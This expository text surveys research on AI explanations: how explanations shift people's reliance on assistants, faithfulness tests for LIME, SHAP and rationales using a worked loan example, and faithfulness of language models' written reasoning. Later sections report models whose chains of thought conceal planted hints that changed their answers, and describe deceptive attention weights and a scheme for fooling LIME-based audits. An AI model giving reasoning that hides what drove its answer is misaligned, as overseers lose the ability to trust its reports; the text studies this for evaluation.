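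Explanations can also make people rely on an assistant more without making their decisions more accurate. Suppose officers review 100 applications and the assistant is right about 50 of them. Without explanations, the officers follow 35 of the right recommendations and 20 of the wrong ones. They decide correctly in 65 cases, the 35 in which they accepted good advice and the 30 in which they rejected bad advice. With explanations, they follow 40 of the right recommendations and 25 of the wrong ones. They now agree with the assistant in 65 cases instead of 55, but they still decide correctly in 65, because five extra mistakes offset the five extra correct decisions.

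That result depends on how often the assistant is right. If it were right in 80 cases out of 100 and the officers followed advice at the same rates as before, explanations would raise the number of correct decisions from 68 to 74. But the officers would catch 10 of the 20 wrong recommendations instead of 12. A bank that looked only at average accuracy would count the explanations as a success, even though it employs the officers partly to catch the assistant's mistakes.

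### Explanations compared with sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question had two possible answers and came with a response from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers had prepared the responses in advance, with or without an explanation and with or without three clickable links. Every participant saw each of the four combinations twice, once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one.

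The table gives the rates Kim and colleagues measured, followed by participants' overall accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on Theta's right and wrong answers. The last row applies the same rates to a hypothetical model that is right 90% of the time.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta when it was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
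| Agreed with Theta when it was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Participants' accuracy, Theta right half the time | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Accuracy if the model were right 90% of the time | 62.7% | 72.1% | 69.2% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people agree more often with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires. Agreement with wrong answers is high in the first column because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. The last row is based on the assumption that people would treat a better model in the same way, which may be false, but it shows why sources alone are not always the best choice. When the model is nearly always right, persuading people to follow it improves their average score.

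Participants rated Theta's justification almost the same on a seven-point scale whether an explanation supported a right answer (5.52) or a wrong one (5.51). Explanations also cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from about two-thirds to just over a quarter, whether or not Theta was right.

The benefit of sources is harder to interpret, because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw the links and ignored them. Participants chose whether to click, so those who clicked may already have been more careful. The links were also real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant links could have the opposite effect by making a wrong answer look trustworthy.

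Some explanations contradicted themselves, which participants could notice without clicking anything. One response included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and the researchers had not planted the contradictions, so other features of those three questions may explain part of the gap.

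### Persuasive explanations and arguments against the answer

If fluent explanations make people more compliant, more persuasive ones might have a stronger effect. Marusich and colleagues tested this with 320 people, who each made 20 predictions about whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about the individual and a prediction from GPT-4o. Depending on their group, they also saw a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, or no explanation.

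Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Reliance did differ, but only the neutral explanations raised it significantly above the level for predictions alone. Reliance declined with the extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, much of the extra reliance came from cases in which GPT-4o was wrong, which may explain why following a fairly accurate model more often did not improve people's decisions.

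An explanation can also give reasons against the answer it accompanies. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to each judge eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1 to hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the answers were correct. The participants knew enough to follow an argument but generally not enough to solve the problems. Each of the five groups of 25 participants saw a different kind of explanation.

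| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support part of this. One-sided arguments did raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But the chain of thought raised acceptance only of right answers, and the summaries slightly raised acceptance of right answers and slightly lowered acceptance of wrong ones. The samples are also small, with about 100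 judgements of wrong answers in each group, so the gap between 54.2% and 46.9% amounts to roughly seven judgements.

People's sense that they understand a model is poor evidence that they do. The participants said the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, but only 56.5% of the chains of thought. Yet a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided arguments after R1 had already answered, so they could not be a record of how R1 reached its answer. Kim and colleagues saw a similar confusion in a preliminary study of 16 people, many of whom took ChatGPT's supporting details as an at least partly true account of how it had reached its answer.

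### A task where explanations improved decisions

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a large gain on one task and none on another. The gain came on logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Eighty university students each answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which got six of the ten right. One group of 20 saw only the model's answer, and each of the other three also saw either an explanation by the model, an explanation by human experts, or the model's stated probability for each option.

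| LSAT group | Accuracy | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Model-written explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Expert-written explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Only the group with model-written explanations scored above 60%, the score anyone could have got by copying the model every time. Of its 24-point advantage over the answer-only group, 16 points came from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. Unlike in the other experiments, people became both more willing to follow good advice and better at rejecting bad advice. They still left more than half of the model's mistakes uncorrected. The evidence that they corrected more mistakes is less secure than the evidence that they were more accurate, because Cohen and colleagues report exactly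 the same test statistic for both, which may be a copying error.

The other task used visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, but seeing the explanation did not raise it further (48.8%). Their confidence stayed flat when they saw the answer and rose only when they saw the explanation. A second experiment compared five groups of 20 students. Those working alone scored 24.6%, and those with AI help scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between the kinds of help.

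Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit a verbal argument better than a spatial pattern, because readers of the puzzle explanations have to translate sentences back into shapes. They acknowledge that they cannot isolate the cause, since the two tasks also used different models and kinds of explanation.

One of those differences, which answer options the explanations covered, may matter a great deal. For the LSAT, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for a short comment on every option. For the puzzles, they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explain only the option it thought best. LSAT readers could therefore compare the case for the model's choice with comments on the other options, much as Miller's contrastive questions require. The two-sided arguments in Palod and colleagues' experiment allowed a similar comparison, and the readers who saw them accepted the fewest wrong answers. The expert explanations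 are evidence against this idea, since the set they came from also covered the alternative options, yet they helped much less.

Whether readers can check an explanation probably matters too. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each comment against the text. When GPT-4o predicted that a student would pass because of regular study and few absences, participants could confirm those facts in the table but not how much they affected the result. Kim and colleagues' participants could check Theta's claims only by opening a source or spotting a contradiction. But the visual puzzles were also complete on the page, and explanations did not help there, so it isn't enough that readers can check an explanation in principle if checking it takes as much work as solving the problem.

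To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to hold the task and model constant and vary only whether the explanation covers the alternatives or how easily readers can check it. They would also need to test people at their own work, because all of these experiments are human-grounded in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense, with students or online participants answering questions that the researchers chose. A loan officer who reviews forty files a day has more expertise than those participants and may have less patience for reading explanations.

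### Faithful highlights and readable stories

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still not help its reader. The bank could send the applicant a list of 200 words from the application, each with a score for its effect on the recommendation. Even if every score were right, the applicant would not learn what to change. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) calls such explanations "formally faithful yet socially unintelligible" and argues that designers should start from how users reason about the subject.

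Naveed and colleagues studied the detection of fake product reviews. A common way to explain a classifier's verdict is to colour the words that contributed most to it, but genuine and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary, so the coloured words can look arbitrary. The researchers first interviewed ten people about how they spot a fake, and the interviewees mentioned signs such as contradictions, excessive detail and a promotional tone. The researchers wrote these signs into a prompt for ChatGPT 5.0, which then classified reviews and explained its verdicts in those terms. In one explanation, it wrote that the reviewer called the product a Christmas gift for a daughter and then a birthday gift for a son.

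In the main study, 166 online participants compared these written explanations with word highlights for six reviews. On a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written explanation much better), their ratings averaged 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust and 1.20 for help with the decision. Some participants still wanted highlights, combined with a short note on why each one mattered.

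These figures show a strong preference, but they do not show that highlights are useless or that the written explanations improve decisions. Participants never had to judge a review, so the study did not measure their accuracy. ChatGPT had also classified all six reviews correctly, so there were no errors for participants to catch or accept. The ratings barely distinguish one benefit from another, since the correlation between satisfaction and understandability was about 0.99. People who liked an explanation seem to have rated it highly on everything.

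The study also did not compare a faithful and an unfaithful account of the same model. The highlights came from a separate classifier, and Naveed and colleagues did not test the faithfulness of either kind of explanation. They state that their prompt was not meant to reproduce the classifier's internal logic, and a second prompt asked ChatGPT for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation". In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) treats faithfulness, plausibility and utility (whether an explanation helps its user achieve a goal) as separate qualities that each need a test. By that standard, the fake-review study provides evidence of plausibility but does not settle whether the explanations were faithful or useful.

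Building explanations around users' existing beliefs is also risky, because the beliefs may be wrong. Several interviewees trusted short, plainly worded reviews, and one admitted that plain English and repeated words had made a fake review seem real. An explanation that cited those features would have been easy to understand and would have confirmed the mistake. An applicant who believes that banks distrust people who change jobs might readily believe that a recent job change caused the refusal, and then stay in an unsuitable job without reducing the debts that were the real cause.

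## Faithfulness of feature attributions and selected rationales

The bank's validator has to find out whether an explanation is true of the model, however readily an applicant would believe it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers should define and test faithfulness separately from plausibility. Suppose the bank trained a second program on thousands of loan officers' explanations and had it write a reason for each refusal. The reasons would sound like a loan officer's, but nothing in the training would tie them to what the assistant had computed. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that plausibility without faithfulness might be the worst possible combination if a judge relied on such an explanation of a defendant's predicted risk of reoffending.

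Much of the research on faithfulness is about two simple forms of explanation. A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to the output. A selected rationale is a set of features, often words from the input, without scores. A common way to produce a rationale is to take the features with the highest attribution scores.

### Why readers cannot judge faithfulness by eye

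Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. They also reject testing faithfulness by whether an explanation improves people's decisions. They imagine a heat map that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Readers would trust the sensible-looking maps, distrust the others and make better decisions, even though none of the maps described the model accurately. By this argument, even the large gain on the LSAT questions in Cohen and colleagues' experiment is not evidence that the explanations were faithful.

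DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) measure how closely models' rationales match human-marked ones in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, but they treat agreement as evidence of plausibility only. A model may reach the right answer from words that no person would pick. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) adds that rationales resembling human ones may score badly on the usual faithfulness tests.

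When a heat map highlights the sky behind a bird, a reader can't tell whether the classifier relies on the sky or the explanation method has failed. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, notes that researchers usually have no ground truth for checking this, because they would need to know the model's internal reasoning. They can still test an explanation by changing the input and watching the output.

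Explanations from a model still need to be checked for faithfulness when its designers call it interpretable. Attention weights set how much information a transformer takes from each token, and many researchers read them as explanations. DeYoung and colleagues cite a series of papers which found that the weights are not faithful explanations in general, probably because each token's activations already contain information from other tokens. They consider it safer to have one model select words as a rationale and a second model predict from those words alone. The second model then cannot use anything outside the rationale, but the first still can. In a system that assesses loan applications, for example, the first model might pass on a sentence about debts only for applicants from certain districts. The applicant's postcode would then affect a refusal without appearing in the rationale.

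### LIME fits a simple model around one case

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is a method for explaining a single prediction of any model, using only the model's inputs and outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, apply it to a text as follows. The program makes many copies of the text with different words deleted at random and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present, giving more influence to the copies closest to the original. Fitting means minimising

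Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*))², with π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

Here *x* is the original text, *z* is an altered copy, *z′* is a list of ones and zeros recording which words remain in it, *f* is the model and *g* is its linear stand-in. *D* measures the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how fast a copy's influence falls with distance. The program also limits *g* to a small number of words, whose weights are the explanation.

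Feature attributions can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly classified about 94% of the test posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", whose link to the labels was a quirk of the collection. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

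The linear stand-in may still misrepresent the model. If the model's output is strongly nonlinear even among texts close to the original, there may be no short list of weights that describes it, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest measuring how well *g* predicts *f* on the altered copies and reporting the error. LIME also generates these copies randomly, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty in the explanation. The validator could run LIME twice on the same application and get two different lists of words.

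### SHAP divides the score among the features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed an attribution method called SHAP, based on a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. Suppose a small scoring model at the bank uses three features (debt ratio, postcode and employment gap) and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.75. To "remove" a feature, the validator replaces the applicant's value with that of a reference applicant whom the bank approved. These are the model's scores for every combination:

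| Features kept from the application | Refusal score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Employment gap | 0.45 |
| Postcode | 0.60 |
| Debt ratio | 0.70 |
| Debt ratio and employment gap | 0.72 |
| Debt ratio and postcode | 0.80 |
| Postcode and employment gap | 0.85 |
| All three | 0.90 |

The applicant scores 0.50 more than the reference. To divide this difference among the features, the validator starts from the reference, switches in the applicant's features one at a time and records how much each adds to the score. These amounts depend on the order, so SHAP averages them over all six orders.

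| Order | Debt ratio adds | Postcode adds | Employment gap adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, postcode, gap | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Debt, gap, postcode | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Postcode, debt, gap | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Postcode, gap, debt | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Gap, debt, postcode | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Gap, postcode, debt | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| **Average** | **0.195** | **0.210** | **0.095** |

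In general, for a set *F* of features, the attribution of feature *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|!] · [*s*(*S* with *i*) − *s*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and *s* is the score. Three features need only eight scores, but thirty need more than a billion, so in practice programs estimate the average from a sample.

The three attributions are correct averages, but a reader could easily mistake each one for the amount the score would fall if only that feature were changed to its reference value. Changing only the debt ratio would lower the score from 0.90 to 0.85, a drop about a quarter the size of its 0.195 attribution, and the bank would still refuse. Changing only the postcode would lower the score to 0.72, and the bank would approve, even though the two features have almost equal attributions.

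Lundberg and Lee proved that only one attribution of this additive kind has three properties. The attributions and the starting score add up to the model's output. A missing feature gets zero. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features, its attribution does not fall. They also showed that LIME's regression yields the same values if it gives the altered copies one particular set of weights, but that with LIME's own hand-picked weights the attributions may not add up.

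The theorem does not specify how to remove a feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the result is unique only after the score for every combination of features has been fixed, and that this choice itself has consequences. Lundberg and Lee define the score as the average prediction for people who share the remaining features. Suppose a model uses only the debt ratio. Its average score is 0.40 across all applicants and 0.50 in the applicant's district, where debts are higher, and it gives this applicant 0.90. If the postcode is added first, it contributes 0.10 and the debt ratio contributes 0.40. If the debt ratio is added first, it contributes 0.50 and the postcode contributes nothing. The postcode's attribution is the average over the two orders, 0.05, even though the model does not use the postcode.

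Many programs avoid this by assuming that features are independent, which Lundberg and Lee list as an optional shortcut. The postcode then gets zero in this example. But the program may have to score combinations that rarely occur, such as a very high debt ratio with no recorded debts. A validator who wants to know whether the model uses postcodes needs the calculation that assumes independence, and would draw the wrong conclusion from the one that doesn't.

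### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two tests for rationales. Sufficiency compares the score for the full input with the score when the model sees only the rationale:

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(rationale only)

Lower is better, because a small difference means that the rationale nearly reproduces the score by itself. Comprehensiveness compares the full input with the input after somebody deletes the rationale:

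comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(input without the rationale)

A larger drop is better because it means the score depended more on what was deleted. DeYoung and colleagues offered these measures as a starting point and said the best way to measure faithfulness was still an open question.

The validator could use them to compare two one-feature explanations of the refusal, "because of the debt ratio" and "because of the postcode".

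| Rationale | Score with the rationale only | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without the rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 0.70 | **0.20** | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Postcode | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.72 | **0.18** |

The debt ratio is the more faithful explanation by sufficiency, but the postcode is more faithful by comprehensiveness. The two tests disagree because the employment gap adds only 0.02 to the score when combined with the debt ratio, but 0.25 when combined with the postcode. Sufficiency tests each rationale without the gap, and the debt ratio leads by 0.10. Comprehensiveness removes each rationale but keeps the gap. Removing the debt ratio leaves the postcode and the gap together, so the score falls less than it does when the postcode is removed. If the gap had added the same amount in both cases, the two tests would have agreed.

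Sufficiency and comprehensiveness still favor different rationales when two features are allowed. Postcode and employment gap have the best sufficiency of any pair (0.05), while debt ratio and postcode have the best comprehensiveness (0.45). The name "sufficiency" can also mislead, because the rationale with the best sufficiency may not be sufficient for the bank's decision. Debt ratio has the best sufficiency of any single feature, but alone it gives a score of 0.70, which is too low for a refusal.

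Infidelity tests the size of the attributions as well as their order. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as the average squared error when someone uses the attributions to predict how a change in the input will change the score:

infidelity = average of (*I* · φ − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])²

Here *I* is the change, drawn from a distribution the tester chooses, and *I* · φ is the change in score that the attributions predict. Lower values are better.

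If the validator removes one feature at a time, the actual drops are 0.05 for the debt ratio, 0.18 for the postcode and 0.10 for the gap. An attribution with those values has an infidelity of zero, while the SHAP values have an infidelity of about 0.007, almost entirely because of the debt ratio. If the validator removes all three features at once, the actual drop is 0.50. The SHAP values add up to 0.50 and have an infidelity of zero, but the single-feature values add up to only 0.33 and have an infidelity of about 0.029. Yeh and colleagues proved that, depending on the distribution of changes, the attribution with the lowest infidelity can be the model's gradient, the effect of removing single features, or the Shapley values behind SHAP. A developer's choice of changes therefore favours one explanation method.

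They also studied sensitivity, which is how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Low sensitivity is not enough on its own, because an explanation that was identical for every input would have the lowest possible sensitivity and describe nothing. In most of their tests, averaging an explanation over nearby inputs reduced both sensitivity and infidelity, so moderate smoothing can help.

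### Making the choices in a test explicit

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that conflicts like the one at the bank also occur in ordinary models. They construct a model with four features in which adding a feature never lowers the score, then compare three attributions of the same output. Each attribution ranks first on a different one of the three tests.

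They propose describing every such test by three choices. The first is which altered inputs to compare with the original. The second is an assessment rule, which says what change in the score counts in the explanation's favour. The third is how to aggregate the assessments into one number, for instance by an average or a correlation. In symbols,

Faith(*e*; *x*, *s*) = 𝒜[ℓ(ω; *s*)], with ω drawn from ν

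where *e* is the explanation, ν is the distribution of comparisons ω, ℓ is the assessment rule and 𝒜 is the aggregation. For comprehensiveness, the only comparison is the input without the rationale, the rule rewards a drop in the score, and there is nothing to average. For sufficiency, the comparison is the rationale by itself and the rule rewards a high score.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published tests in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. This makes it easier to see how the tests differ. For example, comprehensiveness rewards only a drop in the score, while PGI, a test that perturbs the top-ranked features, rewards any large change. If the validator altered the applicant's income and the refusal score rose from 0.80 to 0.95, PGI would count the rise as evidence that income mattered, but a test that rewards only drops would count it as evidence against.

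They recommend that testers justify all three choices by the claim in the explanation, the rules the explanation must satisfy and its purpose. If the bank tells an applicant "your debt ratio alone was enough for a refusal", a test that keeps only the debt ratio is appropriate. If a regulator asks whether the refusal depended on the postcode, the validator has to change the postcode and leave the rest of the application unchanged.

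### A bank's procedure for choosing reasons

Shanklin and colleagues apply this to a procedure that Nair and colleagues at the American bank Wells Fargo published in 2022, and for which the bank later filed a patent application. Lenders in the United States must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal, and the procedure selects those reasons. It groups related features, such as several measures of credit history, into factors and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then divides the difference between their scores among the factors by averaging each factor's effect over every order of switching, as in the example above. The factors with the largest shares are selected as the reasons.

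Shanklin and colleagues show that choosing the largest shares to generate a notice is equivalent to applying a test of faithfulness. The test replaces many groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values. For each group, it records how far the score falls and what fraction of the notice's reasons the group contains. The most faithful notice is the one for which these two quantities correlate most strongly. Shanklin and colleagues then ask whether the bank can justify two of the choices in this test.

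The main reason given for a credit denial can depend on the reference profile with which the applicant is compared. Suppose a model's log-odds of default rise by 0.10 for each percentage point of debt ratio and fall by 0.20 for each year of credit history. An applicant has a ratio of 46% and a history of three years. Compared with someone who barely qualified, with 42% and six years, the ratio contributes 0.40 and the short history 0.60. Compared with an excellent customer, with 25% and ten years, the ratio contributes 2.10 and the history 1.40. A notice limited to one reason would give the short history in the first case and the debt ratio in the second. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the approval threshold, since a notice should tell applicants where they fell short of qualifying. The attribution procedure allows this, but Nair and colleagues illustrated it with a favourable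 profile, set at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

The other choice is how to divide an effect that factors produce jointly. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The procedure assigns 2 to each of the joint factors, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

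Ranking factors by what correcting each one would achieve also has a flaw. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither counts in the ranking. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the way joint effects are divided among factors needs further justification, but they do not offer a replacement rule. They also leave the assessment rule and the aggregation for later work, and they did not test any notices on applicants. Their case study is an argument about what a bank would have to defend, and they did not measure how often the procedure names the wrong reasons.

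### One requirement or several

Both figures in the conflict over the debt ratio and the postcode are exact, so measurement error cannot explain it. Metrics can disagree because they measure the same quantity imperfectly, and one might then average them like the readings of two inaccurate thermometers. Averaging these two exact figures would give a number with no clear meaning.

Shanklin and colleagues argue instead that faithfulness is a single relation that is incompletely specified. Every test they examine checks whether an explanation makes a correct claim about the model's behaviour, but an explanation such as "debt ratio" doesn't specify the claim. It could mean that the debt ratio supports the refusal by itself, or that the refusal depends on it. In their view, the tests disagree because they check different claims.

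Others describe the metrics as measuring different things. Tomsett and colleagues (2020), whom Shanklin and colleagues cite, applied reliability tests from psychometrics to metrics for heat maps and found that the metrics did not measure the same notion of fidelity. The two descriptions are compatible as long as everyone agrees that faithfulness concerns how outputs respond to inputs, since metrics can measure different aspects of that response.

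The agreement may partly result from how Shanklin and colleagues chose their tests. Their scheme admits only tests that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs, so it excludes any that alter or retrain the model. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness by the model's reasoning process, which is a stricter standard than its behaviour. Méloux and colleagues' experiments include different procedures for computing XOR. If two networks used different procedures, every test in the scheme would give identical results for both, although a description of the intermediate steps would be true of only one. Shanklin and colleagues mention a rival conception on which the model's internal computation must run through the explanation, and they limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales. Their view is convincing within that limit, but it does not extend to circuits, or to a language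 model's written reasoning when read as a record of the model's steps.

Jacovi and Goldberg came close to the same diagnosis earlier. They found that many published tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, which XOR contradicts. According to Shanklin and colleagues' summary, the follow-up *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) proposed that an explanation should be faithful to the chain of causes people take it to describe. The bank would therefore need to find out what applicants think "debt ratio" means as an explanation before choosing a test.

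### How attributions can mislead

A simple check is to replace the model's trained parameters with random numbers and run the explanation method again. If the attributions barely change, they cannot reflect anything the model learned. A method that always highlighted the longest words in an application would fail this check, however sensible the words looked. Heap and colleagues used the same logic to test sparse autoencoders on random transformers. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a method that produced arbitrary scores would also pass.

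People can also manipulate explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg describe work by Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), who trained models to imitate another model's predictions while producing different attention weights. DeYoung and colleagues cite Pruthi and colleagues (2020), who found that developers can easily train a model to produce deceptive attention weights. A bank could therefore alter what an attention map shows while keeping its decisions almost unchanged.

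LIME has a different weakness, because its altered copies don't look like real applications. A dishonest bank could add a filter that detects forms with randomly missing words and sends them to a harmless model based on the debt ratio, while a second model uses the postcode to decide on complete forms. LIME would then report the debt ratio for nearly everybody. That report would be accurate only for the altered forms, which the bank doesn't use to make decisions. The validator could expose this by submitting complete, realistic applications that differ only in the postcode.

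Tests that remove features can mislead even when nobody cheats, because they use artificial inputs. If a tester deletes half the words of an application, the score may drop because the remaining text is strange rather than because the deleted words supported the refusal. Shanklin and colleagues list this as a known problem with such tests. They also cite a 2025 comparison in which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that some existing metrics were too unreliable for real use.

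Attributions also hold less information than the model, a limit that better sampling cannot overcome. Consider a second model that starts at 0.40 and always adds 0.195 for the debt ratio, 0.210 for the postcode and 0.095 for the employment gap. Its SHAP values for this applicant are identical to those of the first model. Fixing the debt ratio lowers the second model's score to 0.705, and the bank approves the loan, but the first model's score stays at 0.85 and the bank refuses. Someone who sees only the attributions cannot tell which model the bank uses, and so cannot work out whether paying off the car loan would help. An explainer would have to report the interactions as well, and twenty features have more than a million combinations.

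Jacovi and Goldberg, like Rudin, expect any explanation simpler than the model to be wrong somewhere, so they think researchers gain little by finding more counterexamples. They want measures of how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the metrics in the 362 publications they reviewed into 41 groups and found no consensus on which to use, and Sun notes that conclusions about faithfulness can change with the task and the model. The validator can still measure faithfulness separately for different groups of applicants. If LIME predicted the effect of realistic changes to within 0.02 for applicants near the 43% ceiling, but was off by 0.20 for those with employment gaps, the bank could use it for the first group and look for another method for the second.

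## Faithfulness of a language model's written reasoning

LIME and SHAP run outside the model they explain, but the bank's assistant also writes its own explanation before each recommendation: "Debts are $1,840 a month and income is $4,000. That makes 46%, above the ceiling of 43%, so the bank should refuse." A loan officer can read this chain of thought in seconds. It looks like a record of how the assistant reached its recommendation, and the validator needs to know whether it is one.

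### Two routes from the application to the answer

A language model's written reasoning could be faithful, because each written line feeds into the tokens after it, and some models plainly need to write before they can answer correctly. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested the model Kimi-K2.5 on school mathematics problems. It solved 96% with written reasoning and 2% when it had to answer immediately.

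A model can answer without using the reasoning it wrote. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes two routes from the prompt to the answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. If the second route determines the answer, the written reasoning can be any plausible argument for that answer.

A "faithful" chain of thought can mean one that mentions whatever influenced the answer, one that caused the answer, or one that a reader can use to predict how the model would answer if the input changed.

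One of these claims can be true when another is false. Suppose the applicant's postcode leads the assistant to count a disputed car loan, and the assistant then refuses because of the 46% it has written down. The text caused the refusal but doesn't mention the postcode. Or suppose the assistant writes that the postcode counted against the applicant, but would have refused whatever it wrote. The text then discloses the postcode's influence but had no effect on the refusal. A reader who knows the lending policy may also predict most of the assistant's answers from an argument the assistant made up, as long as nobody changes the postcode.

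### Planted hints

To test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer, researchers usually plant an influence and check whether the text mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by arranging the example questions in a prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter (recounted in Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter on a new question, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks.

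In 2025, Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of hint in questions for two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints it used in about 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 39%. Basu and Chakraborty give the disclosure rate in the same study as 1 to 20%. That range probably describes individual settings, while the higher figures are averages.

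In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to 12 models he classes as open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. Each model first answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint. Young then added a hint that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor believed the answer was B. He kept only the cases where the model switched to the hinted option. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then read the chain of thought and judged whether it acknowledged the hint as a reason for the answer.

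Young's 41,832 runs yielded 10,276 cases in which a written hint had changed the model's answer. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The acknowledgment rate depended little on model size. QwQ and OLMo-3.1 both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

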